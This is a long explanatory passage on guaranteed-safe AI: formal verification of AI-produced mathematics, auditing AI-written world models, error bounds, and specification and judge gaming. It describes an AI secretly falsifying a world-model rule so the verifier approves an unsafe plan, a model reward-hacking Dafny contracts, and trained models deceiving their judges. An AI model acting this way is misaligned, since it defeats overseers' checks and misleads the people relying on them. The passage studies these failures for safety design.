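If someone formalizing Goldbach's conjecture leaves out "> 2", the statement is false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. An AI could then "disprove" the conjecture in one line. If someone writes *n* ≤ *p* + *q* instead of *n* = *p* + *q*, the statement is trivially true, because there is always a prime larger than *n*. A proof checker would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think that a computer had settled a problem nearly three centuries old.

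An unintended hypothesis also weakens a theorem, because "if *H*, then *P*" claims less than *P*. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes an example. Boris Alexeev used an AI prover called Aristotle to prove a formal version of problem 124 from the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version initially contained a hypothesis that nobody had intended. Aristotle's proof happened not to use it, so the result survived, but a proof that did use it would have passed the same check.

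*Formal Conjectures* describes a public collection, run by Google DeepMind, of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open research conjectures. Contributors have fixed 291 *misformalisations*, which are formal statements that don't capture what the mathematician meant. In at least 83% of these, the informal statement was accurate and explicit, but the person or AI formalising it translated it wrongly. The 291 fixes amount to about 4% of the collection's current size, but this isn't an error rate, because it includes only the errors that somebody noticed and because over a third of the statements are supporting ones, such as simple tests of definitions.

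Formalising a problem sometimes shows that the original statement needs correcting. Erdős problem 978 asked whether a polynomial *f* of degree *k* takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (*k* − 2)th power of any prime. If some prime's (*k* − 2)th power divides every value of *f*, the answer is trivially no. Mathematicians who tried to formalise the problem noticed that it needed extra conditions, and the new version excludes this case.

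People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof also regularly tries to prove and disprove statements across the collection. When people inspect its successes, they mostly find faulty statements rather than discoveries. This check works well when an error has made a statement far too easy, as in the second version of Goldbach's conjecture. But a statement that is only slightly too weak may be nearly as hard to prove as the intended one, so no quick proof would expose it.

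Publishing the statement of a problem before anyone has solved it also prevents people who claim a solution from adjusting the statement to suit their proof. Formal proofs of statements already in the collection have confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, both famous questions in geometry. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof used the collection's formal statement with only technical changes, such as different notation.

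### A verified theorem with an unverified explanation

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof both as a paper and in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and reports that they prove some intermediate steps differently. In one lemma, the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. For a later step, the Lean proof has a different bound and a different argument.

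Bastounis and colleagues use a simpler example to explain how this can happen. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factorised *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where *p* is actually 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². The theorem was true and Lean accepted the proof, but the argument they had supplied was still wrong. If the only test of success is that Lean accepts the result, the AI has no reason to preserve the original reasoning.

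Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper contains a mistake, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the final theorem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose can be harder than the halting problem, a standard example of a question that no program can answer in every case. This result concerns the worst case and doesn't predict how often ordinary translations go wrong.

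A mismatch like this wouldn't weaken the guarantee for a battery plan, because the verifier checks the plan and not the AI's explanation of it, but it could still mislead the engineers. Suppose the AI says a plan is safe because the batteries never fall below 30% of capacity, while the certificate relies on the diesel generator. If the engineers then promise the hospital that 30% as a reserve, they are relying on something nobody has proved.

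### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

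A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One had a sign error in a central argument, and the other two depended on a construction that the same error invalidated. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's first article credits outside experts.

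Lean would catch a sign error in a proof, but not one in the statement to be proved. These reports give the number of Lean proofs but don't describe how anyone compared the Lean statements with the intended theorems. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about how to release the work, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel has not endorsed the findings.

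More is known about a smaller release earlier in 2026. OpenAI takes responsibility in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* for the correctness of the manuscripts and their Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an accompanying file that lists twelve main results, with the exact Lean statement and the axioms behind each. Someone checking the translation can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", which presumably means AI agents did the reviewing.

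The same approach would shorten the work on the October release. If each of the 372 families has one main result, 42% is about 156 statements. People could read those much faster than 722 manuscripts, but the readers would have to include experts in fields from number theory to statistical physics. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. According to Infobae's article on the withdrawals, seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal verification.

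*Formal Conjectures* has no comparison with unverified work, but the release could eventually provide one. OpenAI has promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public, so researchers could count the errors in results with and without Lean proofs. They would need to separate faulty proofs from faulty statements, since Lean prevents only faulty proofs. They would also need to consider that OpenAI may have formalised the easier results first.

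## Whether checking an AI-built world model is itself judging outputs

An expert can often read the formal statement of a theorem in a few minutes. A world model may contain thousands of rules, and if an AI writes them, people are again judging something that an AI has produced. This suggests a regress argument against guaranteed-safe AI:

1. People can't write world models by hand for the settings where guaranteed-safe AI would matter most.
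2. AI will therefore write them.
3. A world model that an AI has written is one of that AI's outputs.
4. People can't reliably judge the outputs of an AI capable enough to do this work, which is why they wanted proofs.
5. So people can't validate the world model, and a proof that relies on it gives them little reason for confidence.

A second AI could review the model, but its verdict would be another output for someone to judge.

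### Who writes the model

Step 1 holds only in some settings. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and scientists for epidemics and particle physics. They doubt that anyone could write one for an AI that deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. They note that a model of human behaviour that was both readable and highly accurate would itself be an artificial general intelligence. On the island, engineers can write down the circuits and specify a range for demand, so the regress does not arise.

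*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an online explanation of Dalrymple's earlier plan, describes the most ambitious version of step 2. In this version, language models close to general human ability would build a single formal model from all human knowledge. A critic in the discussion of the plan doubts that such a model could capture enough science, particularly with limited computing power. Even if it could, no one would be able to read it all.

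Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* rejects this division of labour. She writes that "we don't want to fully automate world modelling", because the AI might make mistakes or be scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). She wants narrow AI systems to help human experts by suggesting parts of a model, editing it and generating counterexamples. Ideally, people could still audit the whole model.

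This answers the regress by keeping models small enough for people to check. Suppose ten engineers can each check 100 lines of a model a day, 200 days a year. Together they can audit 200,000 lines a year, which is plenty for a model of the island but probably not for one of a national economy. AI-written summaries would speed up the audit, but the engineers would then be judging the summaries, which are also AI outputs.

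The limit applies to how much of the world the model covers, not to how capable the planner is. An AI far more capable than the engineers can search for battery plans, as long as the engineers can read the model that the verifier uses. If a setting needs a model too large to audit, Ammann's rule requires people to accept a looser model or not use the AI there.

### Why a model may be easier to judge than a plan

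Step 3 is correct, but some outputs are easier to judge than others. The engineers must approve or reject tonight's battery plan before midnight. A world model does not change while they check it, so they can spend months on it and show it to outsiders.

That advantage disappears if the model keeps learning. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that developers could keep training some learned models while they are in use. This would be useful because the island will change as people buy electric cars. But each update creates a new model, and an audit of last month's version may not apply to it.

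People can also divide a model into parts, with one team checking the batteries and another the weather. But the parts may interact, and a model with 20 parts has 190 pairs that could do so, while one with 1,000 parts has 499,500. On the island, a heatwave might raise demand and reduce the capacity of the batteries at the same time. The two teams could each approve their own part even if the model left out the effect of heat on the batteries.

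Another reply is that auditors need to check only that the model is sound, meaning that it includes every outcome that could happen. It doesn't have to be complete, so it can also include outcomes that couldn't happen. This also makes it safer to use an AI the auditors don't trust. They could start with a very loose model and let the AI add possible outcomes, because adding outcomes can't make a sound model unsound. They would need evidence only when the AI proposes removing an outcome.

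But no plan passes under a very loose model, so someone has to remove outcomes from it. The one-sided check saves the auditors a lot of work, but they still have to do the hardest part, which is finding missing outcomes that the model's author didn't think of.

### Models that run but don't match

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about AI-written world models. They created 44 scenarios: 10 toy environments, 9 simple games, 11 open-ended situations and 14 situations in which the right action depends on local norms. They tested their scoring method on hand-written models of the toy environments. For the other scenarios, they asked five language models to turn plain-language descriptions into formal world models, and analysed 410 first attempts.

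Each world model was a *partially observable stochastic game*, which specifies the players, the possible states, the actions open to each player, the probability of each next state and what each player can observe.

The nine games produced 135 world models, three from each language model for each game. A mechanical audit checked, for instance, that the model ran, that its probabilities added up to 1 and that its states and actions were consistent. All but one passed. Djaffal and colleagues then compared each world model with a reference version that they had written themselves. *Coverage*, *C*, is the share of the reference's structure that the AI's model reproduces. *Precision*, *P*, is the share of the AI model's structure that the reference justifies. The F1 score combines them:

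F1 = 2*CP* / (*C* + *P*).

F1 is low if either coverage or precision is low. Suppose the reference for a small grid has 10 transitions between states, and an AI's model reproduces 8 of them and adds 24 others. Coverage is 8/10, or 0.8, precision is 8/32, or 0.25, and F1 is about 0.38.

Of the 134 models that passed the audit, 28 matched the reference exactly. The mean F1 was 0.366 and the median was 0.178. Since an exact match scores 1, the other 106 averaged about 0.2.

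| Language model | Coverage | Precision | Mean F1 | Exact matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 of 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 of 27 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 of 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 of 27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 of 27 |

Claude Opus 5 scored lowest although all 27 of its models passed the audit. For a game with two bid levels, it added more levels, against the instructions, and produced a model with 101 states. Of the 107 models that weren't exact matches, 99 had the wrong number of end states, 55 had extra states and 52 had extra transitions.

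Extra structure can make a world model understate risk, even though a sound over-approximation can allow more than reality does. These models give each outcome a single probability, and the probabilities must add up to 1, so an invented harmless outcome can make the harmful ones look less likely. An invented option can be worse. If an AI adds a nonexistent second diesel generator to its model of the island, the verifier may approve plans that depend on it.

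In the open-ended situations, most of the language models mainly made the opposite error of leaving things out, which is more dangerous in a safety model. Djaffal and colleagues scored these world models against features they expected to find, and four of the five language models had high precision (0.77 to 0.86) but low coverage (0.21 to 0.38).

An automated checklist of required and forbidden content missed most of the differences. It passed all 135 game models, including the 107 that didn't match. In the scenarios about local norms, naming the country lowered the mean F1 for Qwen's models by 0.144 but their checklist score by only 0.019. In one such scenario, a robot handles an anonymous complaint about a manager. Llama's model for India let the robot go from looking at the evidence to punishment in two steps. When the description mentioned Native Americans in the United States, Llama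 produced a chain of 16 states. Djaffal and colleagues haven't yet established whether any of these changes were unjustified.

The low F1 scores probably exaggerate how bad the models are. A game can be formalised in several reasonable ways, and the scoring counts valid differences in detail as mismatches. One of the hand-written toy models passed every other check but scored only 0.68. The mean score also varied more between games, from 0.095 to 0.634, than between language models. Djaffal and colleagues take this as a sign that some descriptions were ambiguous.

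The conditions were also unlike those in a serious project. The researchers switched off the language models' reasoning for the games, and the main results exclude later repairs. The games were small, and the comparison covered only the first three steps. People haven't yet done the planned annotation of the models' meaning, and nobody has tested whether the errors would change a safety verdict.

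Even so, the results support part of the regress argument. Nearly every game model passed the checks a computer could do alone, and the differences were exposed only by comparing the models with a reference that people had already written. A team with a trusted reference for its own problem wouldn't need the AI's model. The study doesn't show whether human auditors would have noticed the faults, and someone who knew the rules of the bidding game might well have spotted the extra bids.

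### Testing a model without understanding all of it

People can test a model's predictions without reading its rules. The island's engineers could withhold some of their meter readings while the AI builds its model, then test how well the model predicts them. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) does something similar with learned models of small artificial worlds, testing them on decisions in 240 worlds not used in development. The evidence needed to certify a model grew with the inverse square of the margin (roughly, how far one decision is ahead of another), so halving the margin quadruples the evidence needed.

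Rare events are a bigger problem. If a fault occurs once in 50 years on average, there is about an 82% chance that ten years of readings contain no example of it. A model that leaves the fault out will then pass the test as easily as one that includes it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed set of training data.

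Past data can also mislead people about what an action would do. An article from the University of York stresses the difference between predicting what is likely and predicting what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. Suppose the island's operators have always started the diesel generator before a storm. The records would show few blackouts during storms, and a model could fit those records accurately while treating storms as harmless. That error would matter once an AI left the generator off.

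An AI can also create conditions that have never existed, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that designers of powerful systems should assume it will. For example, islanders might set their cars to charge at 3 a.m. once they notice that the AI makes electricity cheap then, and old meter readings would not include that behavior.

A model may predict everything relevant to its task and still discard information that matters for safety. In their survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason why predictive accuracy doesn't establish safety. A model of the island might treat a cool battery and an overheated one as the same state because they hold the same charge. It could then forecast the power supply accurately until the overheated battery caught fire.

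Accuracy on a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) sets out principles that require developers to validate a learned environment for its intended use and to test a simulation-trained system in the real world before deploying it. The system must also behave safely in conditions that the simulation omitted or misrepresented, and a runtime monitor and a backup controller would help it do so.

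**Credence in published models**

At level 2 of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, the test of a learned system is whether it gives enough credence to scientists' own models. How much is enough? Suppose the system gives theory *i* a weight *wᵢ*, and a battery plan has a probability *pᵢ* of causing a blackout if that theory is true. The verifier proves that the weighted average is at most ε:

*w₁p₁* + *w₂p₂* + … ≤ ε.

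None of the terms is negative, so each is at most ε, and *pᵢ* ≤ ε/*wᵢ*. If ε is 0.0001 and the true theory has a weight of 0.1, the real risk is at most 0.001. If the true theory has a weight of 0.0001, the bound is 1, which every probability satisfies. The engineers needn't know which theory is true, but the system must give it a reasonable weight.

The test can't help with a danger that nobody has published a model of. It is also less informative if the AI has read the papers, since the AI may give a theory credence because it is well known rather than because the data support it.

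**Agreement between models**

The engineers could also ask several AI systems to build models separately, and then compare the models. If each has a 10% chance of leaving out a certain fault, and their errors are independent, the chance that three all leave it out is 0.1%. If all three learned from the same manuals, and the manuals don't mention the fault, the chance may be close to 10%. Such a shared omission would be a common-mode failure. Wang and colleagues therefore make independence a condition for using one model to evaluate another system, along with coverage of the conditions in which that system will work.

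The engineers learn more when the models disagree than when they agree, because disagreement shows them where to look. At present, the models would disagree often. In Djaffal and colleagues' open-ended situations, average agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.15 to 0.67, depending on the situation. The verifier could also require a plan to be safe according to every model. This would protect against a fault that only one model includes, but the verifier would reject more plans.

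### Concepts that don't match ours

All this is harder if people can't tell what the model's variables mean. A model in a readable modelling language might have a variable called "battery temperature", which engineers can check against a thermometer. A trained neural network may represent the island with a thousand numbers, none of which corresponds to anything people have a name for. An auditor who doesn't know what those numbers represent can't tell what the model leaves out. The specification is also harder to write, because it has to define "blackout" as some set of the model's states.

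Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring models that an AI can convert into ordinary language and back with little error. This helps, but a successful round trip doesn't prove that the words have their usual meaning. If the AI always used "temperature" for some other quantity, the model would still come back unchanged.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers when people can match an AI's features to their own. It represents the match as a linear map called an ontology translation. If people correctly understand a varied enough set of examples, their evaluations are no longer ambiguous. On the island, one of the model's numbers might represent a battery's heat and another its load. If heat and load always rise together in the examples, people can't tell which number is which, but an example with a hot, idle battery would let them distinguish the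 two. People need *n* linearly independent examples to determine a linear map from *n* features. The result assumes that a linear translation exists, which may be false if a human concept has no counterpart in the model.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) show in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* why engineers may not be able to find out what an AI's variables mean just by training it to answer questions about them. In their example, developers train an AI to answer questions about weather reports that include temperature, rainfall and wind speed. They can reward correct answers about these measurements, but they have no record of sunshine, so they can't directly check answers about it.

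The training could produce an AI that reports what it believes, or one that predicts which answer the developers would judge to be true. If the developers' judgments are always right during training, both AIs give the same answers and get the same rewards, so the rewards can't favour the honest one. The two AIs give different answers later, when the developers would judge wrongly. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that relies on feedback and depends only on the AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI. The result also covers systems that aren't agents, such as Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI", which Dalrymple and colleagues list among the ways to build a world model.

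The theorem shows that such training can't guarantee an honest AI, though it might often produce one. Even if an AI has a good record of explaining variables people can check, it may not honestly explain variables they can't check. The theorem doesn't cover methods that examine an AI's internal workings. It also assumes that every question refers to a definite variable. The problem is harder when a human concept matches nothing in the model.

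### An author with a motive

If the AI is careless, its mistakes will be scattered through the model, and auditors can learn a lot from a sample. Suppose a model has 10,000 rules, 100 of them wrong, and auditors check 500 at random. They have about a 99% chance of finding at least one mistake. But if an AI has deliberately falsified a single rule, the same audit has a 5% chance of finding it.

The AI could also put the false rule in a part of the model that tests are unlikely to cover, such as how the island behaves when two faults occur during a storm. If the same AI writes the battery plans, it can use that rule to write an unsafe plan that the verifier will approve. Using separate systems for the model and the plans makes this harder, unless the systems share aims or find a way to cooperate.

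A full audit would examine the false rule, though the auditors might still not recognise it as false. The engineers could also require independent evidence for every rule that excludes a possible outcome. An AI that can only add outcomes to a loose model can make the model useless, but it can't make the guarantee false. This holds only if the outcomes are things that might happen to the island. If the AI can also add equipment or give the backup controller new abilities, it can make a dangerous plan look safe.

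### Where the regress holds

Who wrote the model matters less if people can audit everything in it that bears on the specification and can recognise what is missing. Even if an AI drafted the island's model, engineers who know the grid can compare it with the equipment and widen any range they doubt. The regress also stops without a full audit when failures are frequent and minor enough for people to learn from them. If a supply-chain model makes deliveries of office chairs late, people will soon find its faults.

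Checking an AI-built world model is itself judging outputs when the model is too large or too alien for people to audit and the harm is too rare, too new or too serious to learn about by testing. A model of how a persuasive AI affects a whole population would probably meet both conditions. People might still prefer to judge one such model than a million separate conversations, but the proof would be only as trustworthy as that judgment. If they also suspected the AI that wrote the model, neither good test results nor the AI's own explanations would be enough to reassure them.

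## How errors grow with time horizon and optimisation

Even a good world model is sometimes wrong, and a longer plan gives it more chances to be. Dalrymple and colleagues express this in a short formula. Suppose a verifier has proved a policy safe for *n* steps, and people have reason to believe that the world model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step. The policy is then safe in reality with probability at least

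(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

As long as the model has been right at every step, the proof covers what has happened. The chance that the model has been right throughout is at least 1 − *e* after one step, (1 − *e*)² after two, and so on.

A plan for the island's batteries has 24 hourly steps. The model is wrong in a given hour if something happens that it doesn't allow, such as a demand of 5.5 megawatts when the band stops at 5. If the chance of this is 1 in 1,000 each hour, the chance that the model is right for all 24 hours is at least 0.999²⁴, or about 97.6%. The other 2.4% is possible model error, about 240 times the 1 in 10,000 risk that the verifier proved.

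Keeping model error to 1 in 10,000 a day as well would require an *e* of about 4 in a million, or one wrong hour in 27 years. The engineers can't establish this just by comparing the model with the meters, because claiming it with 95% confidence would take about 720,000 hours (82 years) without a discrepancy. Testing the controller with no model at all would take just as long. They need either other evidence, such as the physics of the circuits or records from similar grids, or a band so wide that demand could hardly leave it.

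A year has 8,760 hourly steps. With *e* at 1 in 1,000, the bound for the year is about 0.016%, which is almost no guarantee. With *e* at 4 in a million, the bound is a little over 96%.

### When one error spoils the hours after it

The formula concerns only whether anything goes wrong. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, also bounds how much goes wrong. It compares the total reward a policy earns in a model with the total it earns in reality. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a version for a fixed number of steps, *H*.

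On the island, let the reward be 1 for every hour with power and 0 for every hour without. Suppose that in every state, the model misplaces at most a share *e* of the probability of what happens next. For instance, it might give a blackout a chance of 1% when the true chance is 1.1%, which misplaces 0.1%. The predicted and actual numbers of hours with power then differ, on average, by at most

*e* × *H*(*H* − 1)/2.

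After *t* hours, at most *t* × *e* of the probability is in the wrong place, and the lemma's bound is the sum of these amounts for *t* from 0 to *H* − 1. With *e* at 0.001, the bound for 24 hours is 0.276 hours, or about 17 minutes. Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the bound, because an early error can affect every later hour. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this growth as the reason some methods use a learned model to look fewer than ten steps ahead.

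For a year, the same formula gives 38,364 hours, although a year has only 8,760. Lobel and Parr explain that the sum counts some probability as going wrong more than once. They instead track the *overlap*, the probability that the model's forecast and reality have in common. After *t* steps this is at least (1 − *e*)ᵗ, the same expression as in Dalrymple and colleagues' formula. The improved bound is

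*H* − (1 − (1 − *e*)ᴴ)/*e*,

which is 0.274 hours for a day and about 7,760 hours for a year.

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound, so nobody can tighten it without further assumptions. On the island, such a case would be a model in which the power never fails, when the real grid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each hour and nobody ever repairs it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how people train models rather than from better analysis.

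Real grids get repaired. If each repair took six hours, the islanders would lose about 52 hours of power a year instead of 7,760. Many model errors also do no harm, such as unexpected demand when the batteries are full. Both formulas therefore give worst-case bounds, not forecasts. The proof guarantees only a 0.016% chance that the island gets through the year without a blackout, but the real chance could be much higher.

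### Shorter guarantees, monitors and backups

Dickson objects that guarantees may be possible only over short periods, which would make them impractical. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that nobody knows how far ahead a verifier can prove a policy safe, but argues that even short guarantees would be useful. The AI could work for a fixed period, then shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it had a new proof. Shorter periods are easier to verify but leave less time to find the next proof.

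Renewal alone doesn't reduce the exposure over a year. If the engineers renew a 24-hour guarantee 365 times with the same model, the bound for the year is

(0.999²⁴)³⁶⁵ = 0.999⁸⁷⁶⁰,

which is the same 0.016% as before. Something has to change between periods. Each new proof can start from fresh meter readings, so yesterday's forecasting errors don't carry over, but this does nothing about a fault that the model leaves out.

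The engineers can also correct the model. If they learn enough each month to halve *e*, the bound for the first year rises to about 23% and hardly falls in later years, because the expected number of wrong hours never exceeds about 1.5. This is still a poor guarantee, and it depends on the engineers noticing the model's errors. If the model ignores ice on the turbine blades, for example, they may not notice until the first icy night.

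*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an automatic form of correction. Several imperfect overseers score an AI's proposed action and a baseline action. The method adds up how far the two sets of scores differ, and adjusts how large a difference it allows as results come in. If sufficiently strict settings eliminate harmful actions, the long-run rate of losses provably approaches a target that people choose. This would suit brief power cuts, which the islanders can count and recover from, but not a harm they can't accept even once, because the method controls only the long-run rate.

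A runtime monitor can help before anyone has corrected the model. If it catches a share *c* of model errors early enough for the backup controller to prevent harm, the dangerous part of *e* falls to *e*(1 − *c*). With *e* at 0.001, the monitor would have to catch about 99.6% of the errors to bring the daily figure to 1 in 10,000. A more sensitive monitor would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms, so the island would spend more time on the backup controller. The monitor also can't react to anything the meters don't measure.

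The backup controller can make the proof about the AI much shorter. Ammann's example is the *black-box simplex architecture*, which would work on the island as follows.

1. The engineers identify the recoverable states, from which the backup controller can keep the power on.
2. Each hour, the verifier checks whether the grid would still be in a recoverable state after two more hours under the AI.
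3. If it wouldn't, the backup controller takes over in the next hour.

Someone still has to prove that the backup controller can keep the power on from every recoverable state for as long as necessary, even though nobody has to prove what the AI will do tomorrow. The proof about the controller also relies on a world model, but it should be easier than one about the AI because the controller is simple and stays the same when the islanders replace the AI. If the world model overestimates how long the diesel will last, some states will count as recoverable when they aren't.

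A safety margin would make single errors less dangerous. Suppose the engineers count a state as recoverable only if the grid could survive one wrong hour, and the monitor hands over control at the end of that hour. A blackout then requires two wrong hours in a row. The daily chance is at most 23 × 0.001², or about 1 in 43,000, if one wrong hour doesn't make the next more likely, though during a storm it probably does.

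### Search turns rare gaps into likely choices

So far *e* has been a fixed number, but it can depend on who chooses the actions. The simulation lemma applies only if the model's error is limited in every state the AI might bring about, but engineers who compare a model with old meter readings learn only its average error in the states the island has already been in.

The 2022 survey includes a second version of the lemma for errors measured on past data, with an extra term for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data. If the island's operators never let the batteries fall below 20% of capacity, nobody knows how accurate the model is at 2%, and the AI's plan may drain the batteries that far.

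If *e* held in every state, search could do only limited damage. Lobel and Parr show that the real performance of the policy that is best according to the model falls short of the best possible by at most twice the lemma's bound. The danger comes from states where the model's error is much larger than *e*, because optimisation may steer the planner towards them. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

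A gap in the specification has the same effect. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of the plans that pass the verifier would cause a harm that the specification leaves out, and that these plans are also the cheapest. A planner that picks the cheapest of *N* passing plans will choose a harmful one with probability

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ᴺ.

A planner that considers 1,000 plans has about a 1% chance of finding the gap. The chance rises to 63% for 100,000 plans and over 99.99% for a million, so a stronger planner is more likely to find the gap even though the gap hasn't grown.

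Harmful plans will often be the cheapest, because avoiding harm costs money. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), whom Dalrymple and colleagues cite, study an AI whose goal covers only some of what a person values. They give conditions under which optimising such a goal indefinitely leaves the person worse off without limit. When everything the person values draws on the same limited resources, the AI can keep doing better on its goal by taking resources from whatever the goal omits. An AI that only has to save diesel and avoid blackouts might wear out the batteries in two years, because its goal doesn't include their value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that people can do better if they update the goal over time, which is another reason to correct a specification between periods.

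Dalrymple and colleagues accept the problem. They refer to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate when a strong planner optimises for it.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a language model wrote programs in Dafny and earned a reward when a formal verifier accepted them. Where the formal contract for a program was weak, the model learned to write programs that returned a constant or did nothing, which met the contract without doing the task. Some tasks came with helper functions that already gave the answer, and the model learned to call them. Its programs soon became short and repetitive.

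The verifier correctly accepted these programs, because they met their contracts. The training also gave partial credit for code that merely compiled, and the model exploited that too. These gaps were easy to find, and the useless programs did no harm. The experiment shows that a correct verifier gives no protection against this kind of failure, but it doesn't indicate how often a planner would find a gap in a specification that engineers had spent months on.

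### When a specification can be met in full

Dalrymple and colleagues respond by requiring that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, in order to "relieve optimisation pressure". Once the island's AI has a plan with a proved risk of 1 in 10,000, it has no reason to take over the island's workshops to build spare batteries, as it might if its goal were to make blackouts as unlikely as possible.

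This removes one incentive, but the islanders also want cheap electricity. Ammann proposes keeping that goal in a separate performance specification. Suppose the AI has found three plans that pass the safety check.

| Plan | Diesel cost per day | Proved risk of a blackout | Effect outside the specification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | £900 | 1 in 50,000 | None |
| B | £800 | 1 in 10,000 | None |
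| C | £700 | 1 in 10,000 | Low evening voltage ruins the clinic's vaccine refrigerators |

The safety specification gives the AI no reason to prefer C, but if the performance goal is to spend as little as possible, the AI will choose it. This happens even though the AI can fully meet the safety specification, because the incentive to choose C comes from the performance goal.

An open-ended performance goal also tends to push risk up to the limit the specification permits, because reserve power costs money and the cheapest plans hold less of it. The engineers may have chosen 1 in 10,000 as the highest risk they would tolerate, but they will get about that risk every day.

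The performance goal could also be one that the AI can fully meet, such as half-full batteries at dawn and a cost of at most £850. Both B and C would then be acceptable, and the AI would have no incentive to choose C or to avoid it. If it chose at random among all the acceptable plans, its chance of picking a harmful one would be only the proportion of those plans that are harmful.

The owners could renew the pressure. When they see that £800 is possible, they may ask for £750 next year, and of these three plans only C meets that target. An AI trying to cause harm could also choose C without any pressure.

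This also conflicts with Ammann's remedy for hidden messages. If the engineers make the answer unique by asking for the cheapest safe plan, they force the AI to choose C.

### Human and AI overseers under the same pressure

Output evaluation has a similar problem, because an AI can learn what its overseers wrongly accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems. A smaller model, Flash Lite, judged the answers and did not learn from its mistakes. The first model started slightly below the judge's level and soon overtook it. As training went on, the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth. The first model's reward rose, but its accuracy peaked and then fell.

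A weaker judge made this happen faster. The judge stayed reliable for much longer with debate, in which a second copy of the trained model criticised each answer before the judge decided. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. But debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the criticisms. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was right.

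*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested much smaller models on school mathematics problems, with most judges at least as large as the model they judged. When a 3-billion-parameter judge graded a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 27% to 86%, and the model's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, that share rose from 16% to 47%, and accuracy stayed at 33%.

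So an overseer can become unreliable without being weaker than the AI. It may be enough that the overseer, like a flawed specification, stays the same while the AI trains against it. Kenton and colleagues say the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the AI. Wang found that the depth of the deception was more closely related to the judge's initial ability to tell right from wrong than to the gap between judge and AI, but 12 pairings of model and judge were too few to separate the two explanations.

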